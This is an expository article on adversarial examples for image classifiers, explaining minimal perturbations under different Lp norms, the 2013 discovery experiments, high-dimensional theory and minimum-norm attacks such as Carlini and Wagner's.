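# Adversarial examples as smallest perturbations, and how the choice of distance defines a successful attack

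## Classifiers, perturbations and the 2013 discovery

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gives the wrong answer. For example, a model may mislabel an altered photograph of a panda that a person still recognizes as a panda. Many authors also require the alteration to be the smallest that works. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), defines an adversarial example as an input that the model originally labels correctly, altered by the minimal change that gives it another label. "Minimal" depends on a measure of distance, and researchers use several. The choice of measure determines which altered input counts as the closest, and sometimes whether an attack has succeeded.

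Most of the research concerns programs that label images, and the vocabulary comes from there.

### Images, scores and boundaries

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and read off row by row as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 of these numbers. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so the 224 × 224 colour images that many networks take as input have 150,528 numbers each. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Changing the image means moving to another point, and the perturbation is the difference between the two. If x is the original image and r is the perturbation, the new image is x + r.

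A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to such a point. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "ship" become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs "cat". Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the classifier always outputs the label with the largest logit.

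A loss function measures, as a single number, how far the classifier's output is from a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. In the example, the loss is about 0.4 for "cat" and about 2.4 for "ship".

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on correctly labelled images. This requires the gradient of the loss, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An algorithm called backpropagation computes it layer by layer. The same algorithm also gives the gradient with respect to the input, with one rate for every number in the image. If the rate for a pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the network can therefore keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss for the correct label or lower the loss for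 a wrong label they choose.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the classifier switches from one label to another, which happens where the two labels' scores are equal. The boundary between two labels is flat for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels, and generally curved for a neural network. A perturbation changes the label when it moves the image across a boundary.

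### The size of a perturbation

Nearly all the work on adversarial examples measures perturbations with the Lp norms, a family that has one member for each value of p. For a perturbation r with n numbers, the formula is

‖r‖ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + |r₂|ᵖ + … + |rₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Take an image of only three pixels and the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4), which brightens the first pixel, leaves the second alone and darkens the third. Four of the norms give it four different sizes:

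- L0 counts the changed coordinates: 2.
- L1 adds up the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.4.

The formula approaches L-infinity as p grows without limit. L0 is called a norm but isn't strictly one, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change its L0 size. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed.

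Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. The perturbation (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) is larger than (0.3, 0, −0.4) under L0, L1 and L2 but smaller under L-infinity.

### The experiments of 2013

People had fooled classifiers on purpose before 2013. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such attacks to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. Early attackers of spam filters did not limit themselves to small changes, and Serban and colleagues point out that attacks in that literature could modify every character of an e-mail.

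According to NIST, two groups independently discovered in 2013 that the gradient could effectively guide the search for adversarial examples. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, a later version of the 2013 paper), from the group in computer security, describes an attack that lowers a classifier's "malicious" score step by step while keeping the modified file within a maximum distance of the original. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector. The distance represented the attacker's effort, so the two files did not have to look alike to a person.

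The other group worked on image recognition, and its paper introduced the term "adversarial examples". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the assumption that a network that labels new photographs well is also stable close to the photographs it has learned from. This seemed safe at the time because an imperceptible change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that produced the label, using an optimisation method that finds it only approximately. The search succeeded on every network and for every image they tried.

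They measured the size of each perturbation by its "distortion", the root-mean-square change per pixel. Distortion is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values, which makes images of different sizes comparable. On AlexNet, a leading network of the time for labelling photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The network labelled every altered photograph they printed as "ostrich". They had drawn the examples at random, which made them much stronger evidence than a few hand-picked failures would have been.

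The more telling comparison comes from the small networks they trained on MNIST. For each network, they recorded the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to 0% and, for reference, the errors caused by Gaussian noise. This noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation sets the size of the noise.

| Classifier | Error on unaltered training images | Average distortion for 0% accuracy | Error under noise of 0.1 | Error under noise of 0.3 |
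|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Network built on an autoencoder | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Linear, light penalty on large weights | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, heavy penalty on large weights | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |

The two sigmoid networks, named for the S-shaped function that each unit applies, were good classifiers, with about 1.6% errors on digits not used in training. A distortion of about 0.06 made them misclassify every image, while larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused them no errors. Szegedy and colleagues also printed digits under noise of standard deviation 1, which makes them hardly readable. Accuracy was still 51%, though the paper does not name the network behind that figure. The linear rows show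 that the weakness does not require a deep network, and that the classifier that was hardest to fool was also wrong on a fifth of the unaltered images.

To test whether each search merely exploits accidents of one network, the group split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on them. Perturbations that always fooled a network trained on the first half had little effect on a network of the same shape trained on the second, which misclassified 5.9% of the altered images and 2.1% of the unaltered ones. When the group enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of that size. So the harmful directions depend partly on the individual network and partly on the task, or at least on what networks of this kind learn from it.

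### Why noise misses what a search finds

Random noise affects a classifier much less than a perturbation found by search because the input has many dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 weights, each of magnitude 0.05 and with mixed signs, and every pixel changes by 0.1. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up and the score moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel. The score change is then zero on average and typically about 0.14 in size, which is 28 times smaller. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that adversarial examples exist mainly because many tiny changes, each harmless alone, can add up to a large change in the score.

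The factor of 28 is the square root of 784, the number of dimensions, and the same relationship holds more generally. Suppose the nearest boundary is flat and lies at distance D. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary crosses it at length D, but one in a random direction in a space of d dimensions runs almost parallel to the boundary and needs a length of about √d times D to cross. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for linear classifiers, extended it to boundaries with small curvature, and found that the estimate fitted the deep networks of the day well. It also roughly fits the 2013 figures. Multiplying a distortion of 0.06 by 28 gives about 1.7 as the noise level at which digits should start to flip in large numbers, and in the experiment about half had flipped at 1. Because the network is unnamed and the search was approximate,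 the estimate can only be expected to give the right order of magnitude.

A random draw almost never hits a harmful direction, but an attacker can find one easily, even with a restricted search. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only within a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace has 1% of the input dimensions, the smallest adversarial perturbation inside it is only about ten times as long as the smallest one overall.

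The first explanation of adversarial examples has not lasted. Szegedy and colleagues pictured them as low-probability "pockets", perhaps scattered densely among normal inputs as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues followed single directions outward from an image and found long unbroken stretches of misclassified inputs. On their account, the direction of the perturbation is what matters, and almost any large enough step in a bad direction causes a misclassification. They also trained digit networks on randomly perturbed images to see whether this would help. These networks still misclassified 86% and 90% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89% for a similar network trained without the noise.

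More recent theory suggests that networks can have this weakness without learning it. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the type to which AlexNet belongs, with random weights and no training. They proved that a single gradient step very probably changes the output, and that for typical inputs the step need only be of the order of 1/√d of the image's L2 length. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU. The result does not show how training changes the weakness, but it makes it harder to attribute the whole problem to bad data.

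AlexNet and the small sigmoid networks are outdated, and their distortion figures do not describe current systems, but the weakness remains. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard network that labels 94.78% of small colour photographs correctly, but none of them when an attacker may shift every value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Training on attacked images makes networks much more resistant, but they still lose accuracy under attack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong classifiers trained this way, whose accuracy on larger photographs falls from 71–80% to 42–62% under shifts of at most 4/255.

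## The smallest perturbation that changes the output

The search that Szegedy and colleagues ran in 2013 was an approximate solution to a minimisation problem, and most later definitions of an adversarial example are versions of the same problem. Write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to an input x. The minimal perturbation is the r that solves

minimise D(x, x + r)

subject to C(x + r) ≠ C(x), with x + r a valid input.

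D is the distance. When it comes from an Lp norm, D(x, x + r) is ‖r‖ₚ. Solving the problem gives both a perturbation and its size. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls this size the robustness of the classifier at x. The larger it is, the more an attacker has to change the input. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) allows any quantity to be minimised over any set of allowed perturbations, so this formulation also covers distances that are not norms.

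### The parts of the definition

The starting input x is fixed, so the solution applies only to that input. For a given classifier, each image in a test set has its own minimal distance, and any single figure for the classifier's robustness is an average or other summary of these distances.

An untargeted attack accepts any new label, so it requires only C(x + r) ≠ C(x). A targeted attack requires C(x + r) = t for a chosen label t, which is the version that Szegedy and colleagues solved. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima over all wrong labels. Carlini and Wagner used this relationship in their experiments, attacking towards every wrong label in turn and reporting results for the easiest target, the hardest one and one drawn at random.

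Another choice is whether the new label must differ from the classifier's original label or from the correct one. The two conditions are the same for an image that the classifier gets right. If the classifier already gets the image wrong, the second condition is met without any perturbation, so the minimal distance is zero. Carlini and Wagner point out that 20% of images therefore need no change when a classifier has 80% accuracy. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use the first condition. Their measure does not use the true labels, and it is larger on average because misclassified images have a positive distance.

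The difference is clearest for a classifier that labels every image "cat". No perturbation changes its output, so the distance is infinite by convention. If the perturbation only has to result in a wrong label, the distance is still infinite for pictures of cats, but it is zero for all other pictures because they are already mislabeled.

The last part is validity. Szegedy and colleagues required every value of x + r to stay between 0 and 1, since a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain the constraint as a security requirement, because a defender could immediately spot an image with out-of-range pixel values, but they leave it out of most of their own analysis, which is about geometry. Ordinary image files are more restrictive than the range from 0 to 1 because they store only 256 levels per value, so rounding can undo a very small perturbation.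 Outside images, validity can mean something else. For example, an altered malware file is useful to an attacker only if it still works as malware.

### Why the minimum is the distance to the boundary

Leaving the validity constraint aside, the untargeted minimum is the distance from the input x to the decision boundary. If a perturbation r changes the label, the straight line from x to x + r meets the boundary at some point x + γr, with γ between 0 and 1. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, γr is γ times as large as r, so r can't be smaller than the distance from x to the boundary. Inputs just beyond the nearest boundary point have a different label, so a perturbation only marginally larger than that distance is enough to change the label.

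Two labels tie on the decision boundary. If the classifier resolves ties in favour of the original label, no smallest successful perturbation exists, because any successful one can be shortened slightly and still succeed. Fawzi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a tie as a change of label. DeepFool has to cross the boundary to change the classifier's output, so it enlarges its final perturbation by 2%.

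*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) lists two properties that identify a minimal L2 perturbation: it ends on the boundary and meets the boundary at a right angle. If it met a smooth boundary at any other angle, a nearby boundary point would be closer to the input. L0 counts only the coordinates that change, and shrinking a perturbation does not reduce that count, so an L0-minimal perturbation can end far beyond the boundary.

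Several perturbations can share the minimal size, so an input may have more than one closest adversarial example. For example, an input halfway between two parallel decision boundaries can cross either one with a perturbation of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the minimiser might not be unique and picked one arbitrarily.

### A linear classifier worked in full

For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the output can be calculated by hand. Suppose an image has only two brightness values, x = (2, 2), on an arbitrary scale. The classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w = (3, 4) and b = −4, so the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4. It outputs one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Here the score is 6 + 8 − 4 = 10, and the attacker has to bring it down to zero. Any perturbation (r₁, r₂) with 3r₁ + 4r₂ = −10 does this, and which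 one is smallest depends on how distance is measured.

Under L2, the score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w. The vector w = (3, 4) has length 5, so each unit of distance in that direction lowers the score by 5, and the attacker needs 2 units. The smallest perturbation is therefore −2 × (3/5, 4/5) = (−1.2, −1.6).

The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so moving both values by t gives a distance of t. The score then falls by 3t + 4t = 7t, and a drop of 10 requires t = 10/7, or about 1.43.

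L1 distance measures the total change across all values. Changing the first value by one unit can lower the score by 3, and changing the second by one unit can lower it by 4, so the smallest perturbation that changes the output lowers only the second value, by 2.5.

Under L0, changing either value alone is enough if values are unbounded. The first can fall by 10/3 or the second by 2.5.

| Distance | Minimal perturbation | Size | Size if no value may fall below 0 |
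|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 2 |
| L-infinity | (−1.43, −1.43) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| L1 | (0, −2.5) | 2.5 | 2.67 |
| L0 | (0, −2.5) or (−3.33, 0) | 1 | 2 |

Each solution is the smallest only under its own distance. The L2 solution has an L-infinity size of 1.6, above the minimum of 1.43, and an L1 size of 2.8, above the minimum of 2.5.

The last column shows the effect of the validity constraint. The L2 and L-infinity solutions stay the same because they end at (0.8, 0.4) and (0.57, 0.57), where both values are still positive. Lowering the second value by 2.5 would take it to −0.5. If negative brightness is not allowed, the attacker can lower it only to 0 and must also lower the first value, which raises the L1 size to 2.67. Changing one value is no longer enough, so the L0 size doubles. Without a limit on the values, the L0 distance of any linear classifier with at least one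 nonzero weight is at most 1, so L0 is informative only when the range of each pixel limits how much one pixel can contribute.

The constraint can also remove every solution. With b = 1 and the starting point (1, 1.5), the score is again 10, but no input with non-negative values has a score below 1. The distance formula still gives 2 under L2, although no valid adversarial example exists.

### The general formula and the dual norm

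The same reasoning works for any number of dimensions and any p of at least 1. Let s be the score w·x + b. The attacker needs w·r = −s. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits how much a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖r‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Since |w·r| must equal |s|, the size of the perturbation is at least |s| / ‖w‖_q. This bound is attainable, so

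minimal size = |s| / ‖w‖_q.

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of ‖·‖ₚ and measures the largest change in score that one unit of perturbation can produce. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other. In the example, the dual norm of (3, 4) is 5 for L2 perturbations, 3 + 4 = 7 for L-infinity and the larger weight, 4, for L1. The smallest perturbations therefore have sizes 10/5, 10/7 and 10/4, as before. The formula does not cover L0 because L0 is not a norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive their Lp version of DeepFool from this inequality, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the result for every p of at least 1 and credits it to Melachrinoudis (1997).

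The perturbation that attains the bound changes each coordinate against the sign of its weight, by an amount proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1. The choice of distance therefore determines the perturbation's direction as well as its size. In the example, the change in the first value is 0.75 times the change in the second under L2. This ratio rises to 1 as p grows towards infinity and drops to 0 as p falls towards 1. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows the same pattern on a photograph and the deep network VGG-19, where the perturbation covers all the pixels for large p and only a few for p close to 1.

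*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) treats the choice of norm as a technical point that matters little in practice, except that it fixes the direction of the search. That exception is important because two attackers who use different norms against the same classifier look for different images, and a change that is minimal under one norm may be larger than necessary under the other.

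With more than two labels, each wrong label has its own boundary with the current one. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary with label k is the current label's score lead over k divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weights. The label with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose the scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", and the weight difference from "cat" has L2 length 1 for "dog" and 4 for "ship". The boundary with "dog" is then at distance 1/1 = 1 and the boundary with "ship" at 2/4 = 0.5, so the smallest untargeted perturbation changes the label to "ship". A targeted attack may need a larger perturbation than the distance to the target's boundary, because the target's score must exceed every other label's.

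No such formula exists for a neural network, so an algorithm has to search for the minimum. The linear case is still a useful guide, because Franceschi and colleagues show that where the boundary is nearly flat, the gradient of the score at the closest boundary point takes the place of w.

### Why minimal perturbations are small in high dimension

The formula also shows how the minimal perturbation size depends on the number of input values, n. If all n weights have the same magnitude m, the dual norm is mn for L-infinity, m√n for L2 and m for L1. If the score s stays the same as n grows, the minimal L-infinity size falls in proportion to 1/n and the minimal L2 size in proportion to 1/√n. The minimal L1 size stays the same, because changing a single input value is enough to achieve it, whatever the value of n.

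Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes add up under the L-infinity distance. Changing each of n input values by ε can move the score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. They noted that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not depend on one. But with weights of magnitude 0.05, a change of 1/255 per value can move the score by about 0.15 for an MNIST digit and by about 30 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values.

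Logistic regression, a linear classifier, had an error rate of 1.6% when trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear classifier, the sign of each weight gives the exact direction in which changing a pixel does the most damage. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in that direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. The decision boundary therefore lay within an L-infinity distance of 0.25 for nearly all the digits. The perturbation did not look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

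The argument depends on the score staying small as n grows, and adding pixels does not guarantee this. If we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with four copies, and give each copy a quarter of the old weight, the input has four times as many dimensions, but the score and the minimal L-infinity size stay the same. The minimal L2 size and the L2 length of the image both double. The perturbation is small when the score is small compared with what the weights could produce if the input were aligned with them. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states this condition for a linear classifier without b as |w·x| ≪ ‖w‖.

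Random weights meet this condition in a relative sense. Most of their contributions to the score cancel, which leaves a typical score of about m‖x‖₂. Dividing by the dual norm m√n gives a minimal L2 perturbation of about ‖x‖₂/√n, or 1/√n of the image's length. This is 3.6% for an MNIST digit and 0.26% for the colour photograph.

Trained networks turn out to be of a similar order. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the average minimal L2 perturbation, relative to the length of the image, for two networks on each of three collections of images:

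| Images | Number of values | 1/√n | Average relative perturbation, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 0.036 | 0.11 and 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.023 and 0.030 |
| ImageNet, larger colour photographs | about 150,000 | 0.0026 | 0.0019 and 0.0027 |

The agreement on ImageNet is partly luck. The three collections differ in much more than dimension, and a search for the minimum can overestimate it. Changing the output of the digit networks takes a perturbation three to six times larger than the random-weight estimate, perhaps because digits are an easier task. Still, the relative perturbation falls by a factor of 40 to 100 from digits to photographs, while the random-weight estimate predicts a factor of 14.

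As the previous section explained, random noise in d dimensions has to be about √d times as long as the minimal L2 perturbation to change the output. Franceschi and colleagues extended this comparison to other norms. For noise drawn uniformly from all perturbations up to a given Lp size, the factor is on the order of d^(1/p) × ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂. For typical weights, this is about √d for every p above 1 and about √(2d ln d) for L1. In 150,528 dimensions, the factors are roughly 390 and 1,900.

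The L-infinity factor depends on the weights, though. If a classifier uses only one pixel, the factor is about 1, and random noise works nearly as well as an adversarial perturbation.

A small example from the 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues shows that dimension is not the whole explanation. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a if the line is vertical, and darker by a if it is horizontal. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels sorts the images perfectly, but an attacker can defeat it by removing the offset. In a 5 × 5 image with a = 0.02, this takes a perturbation of L2 size 0.1, whereas turning one line into the other takes about 2.8. No other linear classifier with perfect accuracy is more robust on average. For 2 × 2 images, the paper also gives a quadratic classifier that responds to the direction of the line, and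 the smallest perturbation that fools it visibly alters the line. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples come from classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. The example supports this for linear classifiers, which can only use the brightness here, but deep networks are far more flexible and still have adversarial examples.

### The theorem on convolutional networks

The theorem by Daniely and Mehalel, mentioned in the previous section, extends the random-weight estimate to convolutional networks with many layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. Each position holds several values, called channels, and a colour photograph has three. The theorem's network stacks several of these layers and ends in a single weighted sum, whose sign is the label. All the weights are drawn independently from bell curves, which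 is a standard starting point for training.

For any given input whose values are at most 1 in magnitude, with probability at least 0.95 over the choice of weights, a single step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output, and the step's L2 length is at most a constant that does not depend on the size of the image. If most of the N input values are well away from zero, ‖x‖₂ grows like √N, so a constant length is of the order of ‖x‖₂/√N, which matches the linear estimate. This order is essentially the best possible, because a random linear classifier cannot be fooled by a perturbation of smaller order.

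Besides a fixed number of layers, the proof needs conditions on the channels and on the activation function:

- The number of channels must not increase too much from one layer to the next. It may not exceed the number of positions, and at every stage, including the input, it must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions.
- The activation function is zero at zero and has two continuous, bounded derivatives. It may be flat on one side of zero, but not at both r and −r.

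Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would also work for ReLU, which the second condition excludes. The condition on channels is a bigger problem for images, because a colour photograph has three channels at any resolution, so large enough photographs violate it.

The proof follows the same outline as the linear calculation. With high probability, the output at x is at most some constant a in magnitude, and the gradient there has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill for that distance therefore lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The ratio a/C corresponds to |s| / ‖w‖₂ in the linear formula. Most of the proof shows that the gradient is long enough and changes slowly enough, and a further argument replaces the continuous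 path with one step.

An earlier paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025), covers some of the missing cases. It proves that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, with no limit on how quickly the number of channels may grow. If the activation function is odd, meaning σ(−x) = −σ(x), only the first layer has to be random and convolutional, and the rest of the network can have any depth.

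Rotating the channels of the input has the same effect as drawing new random weights. With an odd activation function, negating the input negates the output, so at least half of all rotations give a nonnegative output and at least half give a nonpositive one. In high dimension, any set that contains half of the rotations comes very close to almost all the others, so a slight rotation is usually enough to change the sign.

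This argument does not show how to find the perturbation, and the distance it guarantees is generally larger. With d channels at each of n positions, the guarantee for typical inputs is on the order of ‖x‖₂/√(d × min(d, n)). It reaches the best order, ‖x‖₂/√(dn), only when there are at least as many channels as positions, but images normally have far more positions than channels.

### What the definition leaves open

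The minimisation problem does not explicitly require the true label to stay the same. It constrains only the classifier's output and the validity of the input, on the assumption that a small enough perturbation will preserve the true label. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, object that if an attacker turned a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, the usual definition would count the result as an adversarial example, even if people and the classifier both now call it a cat.

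*Mathematical theory of deep learning* considers the case where the true label also comes from a linear rule, and compares the distance from x to the classifier's boundary with the distance from x to the true boundary. If the true boundary is farther away, the minimal perturbation can cross the classifier's boundary without reaching the true one. If the true boundary is closer, the attacker may still succeed by moving x in another direction, provided the angle between the two boundaries is large enough.

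*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) adds a stricter condition: the perturbation must leave the true score unchanged. In the two-value example, suppose the true label depends only on the second value. The minimal L2 perturbation lowers that value from 2 to 0.4, which may well change the right answer. An attack that keeps the second value fixed must lower the first by 10/3, so the minimal L2 size rises from 2 to 3.33. If negative values are invalid, no such attack exists, because the model's score cannot fall below 4 while the second value stays at 2.

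## How the smallest perturbation is found and bounded

Because the linear formula does not apply to neural networks, researchers use search algorithms called minimum-norm attacks. A search can miss the closest adversarial example, so the perturbation it returns may be larger than necessary. Other methods prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label.

### Why the search is hard

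A minimisation problem is convex if the quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped and the straight line between any two allowed points contains only allowed points. In a convex problem, every downhill path leads to the overall minimum. The Lp norms with p of at least 1 are convex, and so is the set of inputs to which a linear classifier gives a chosen label. For a neural network, that set is usually not convex, because it has dents and may consist of separate pieces.

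A search for the smallest perturbation can stop at a local minimum even when the classifier has only two inputs. Suppose the inputs are unbounded, the score is 2 − x₁ − x₂², and the label changes when the score falls below zero. At the starting point (0, 0.5), the score is 1.75. The boundary is a parabola, and its closest point to the start, about (0.31, 1.30), is at an L2 distance of 0.858. The other arm of the parabola has a local minimum at about (0.72, −1.13), at a distance of 1.78. A search that reaches this arm and moves along the boundary to shorten its perturbation will stop there, with a perturbation about twice as long as necessary. Both points lie on the boundary, and both perturbations meet it at a right angle, so these two conditions cannot distinguish the overall minimum from a local one.

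A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, in which case the unit is "on", and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, a ReLU network is linear, and finding the closest adversarial example in that part of the input space is an easy convex problem. But 200 units have up to 2²⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁶⁰. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes the minimisation problem as NP-hard, citing a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so some networks can be much easier.

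### The penalty method of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint on the label with a penalty. For a target label t, they solved

minimise c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, t), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalizes a longer perturbation. They used a version of L-BFGS that keeps each pixel within its range. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimization algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. After each run, they adjusted c and started again. The paper describes a search for the smallest suitable c, but because c multiplies the perturbation's size, a larger c gives a shorter perturbation. The search should therefore look for the largest c at which the network still outputs the target label.

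Szegedy and colleagues noted that the method would be exact if the loss were convex, but that it gives only an approximation for neural networks.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but attached the constant to the other term:

minimise D(x, x + r) + c × f(x + r).

Here f is any function that is zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target label. They compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 MNIST attacks, with 20 values of c per attack and 10,000 gradient steps for each value. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations for four of the candidates, with the success rate in brackets.

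| What f measures | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss for the target | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Target's probability compared with the highest other probability | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Target's probability compared with 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Target's logit compared with the highest other logit | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

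The averages cover only successful attacks, so a small average perturbation with a low success rate means that the attack worked only on easy images. In Carlini and Wagner's figures, cross-entropy always succeeded, with perturbations only 25 to 29% longer than those of the logit difference. This doesn't match their statement that cross-entropy is the worst function and that the best and worst differ in quality by a factor of three. That factor fits the comparison with 0.5, which needed perturbations 2.6 to 3.9 times as long for the easiest target, depending on how the attack kept pixels within their range.

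The logit difference works well because it changes at a fairly steady rate on the way to the adversarial example. The target's probability is almost zero near the original image and hardly responds to changes in the pixels. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary, where the search moves quickly towards the target label and the distance has almost no effect.

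To keep pixels within their range, the attack searches over a new variable w instead of the pixels themselves:

new pixel value = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. The attack can then use any optimisation algorithm, including those that cannot handle limits. For the best choices of f, cutting off out-of-range values after each step instead gave perturbations of almost the same length. If rounding the values for an image file undoes the change of label, a further search adjusts one value at a time to restore it.

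The attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence that had looked very strong. The defender trains one network, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape. During both rounds of training, the logits are divided by a constant, typically 100. The second network is then used without this division, which makes its logits so large that the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Earlier attacks relied on that gradient, so their success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%.

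Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits directly and succeeded on 100% of the images under L0, L2 and L-infinity. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 size of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. So the defence had moved the decision boundary somewhat further from the images, but the attack success rate had fallen to 0.5% mostly because earlier searches failed to find nearby adversarial examples. The L-BFGS attack also works on distilled networks if it uses Carlini and Wagner's objective.

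### Whether the penalty gives the same minimum

Carlini and Wagner state that the penalty form is equivalent to the original problem, in the sense that for some c both have the same optimal solution. Whether this holds depends on f. Suppose an attacker can only leave the image alone (size 0, f = 4), use a perturbation of size 2 that just reaches the target label (f = 0), or use one of size 3 that goes far beyond the boundary (f = −6). The smallest successful perturbation is the one of size 2. The penalised totals are 4c, 2 and 3 − 6c, so no c makes 2 the smallest, because c would have to be both above 1/2 and below 1/6. As c rises, the option with the lowest total changes from no perturbation to the one of size 3, without ever being the one of size 2.

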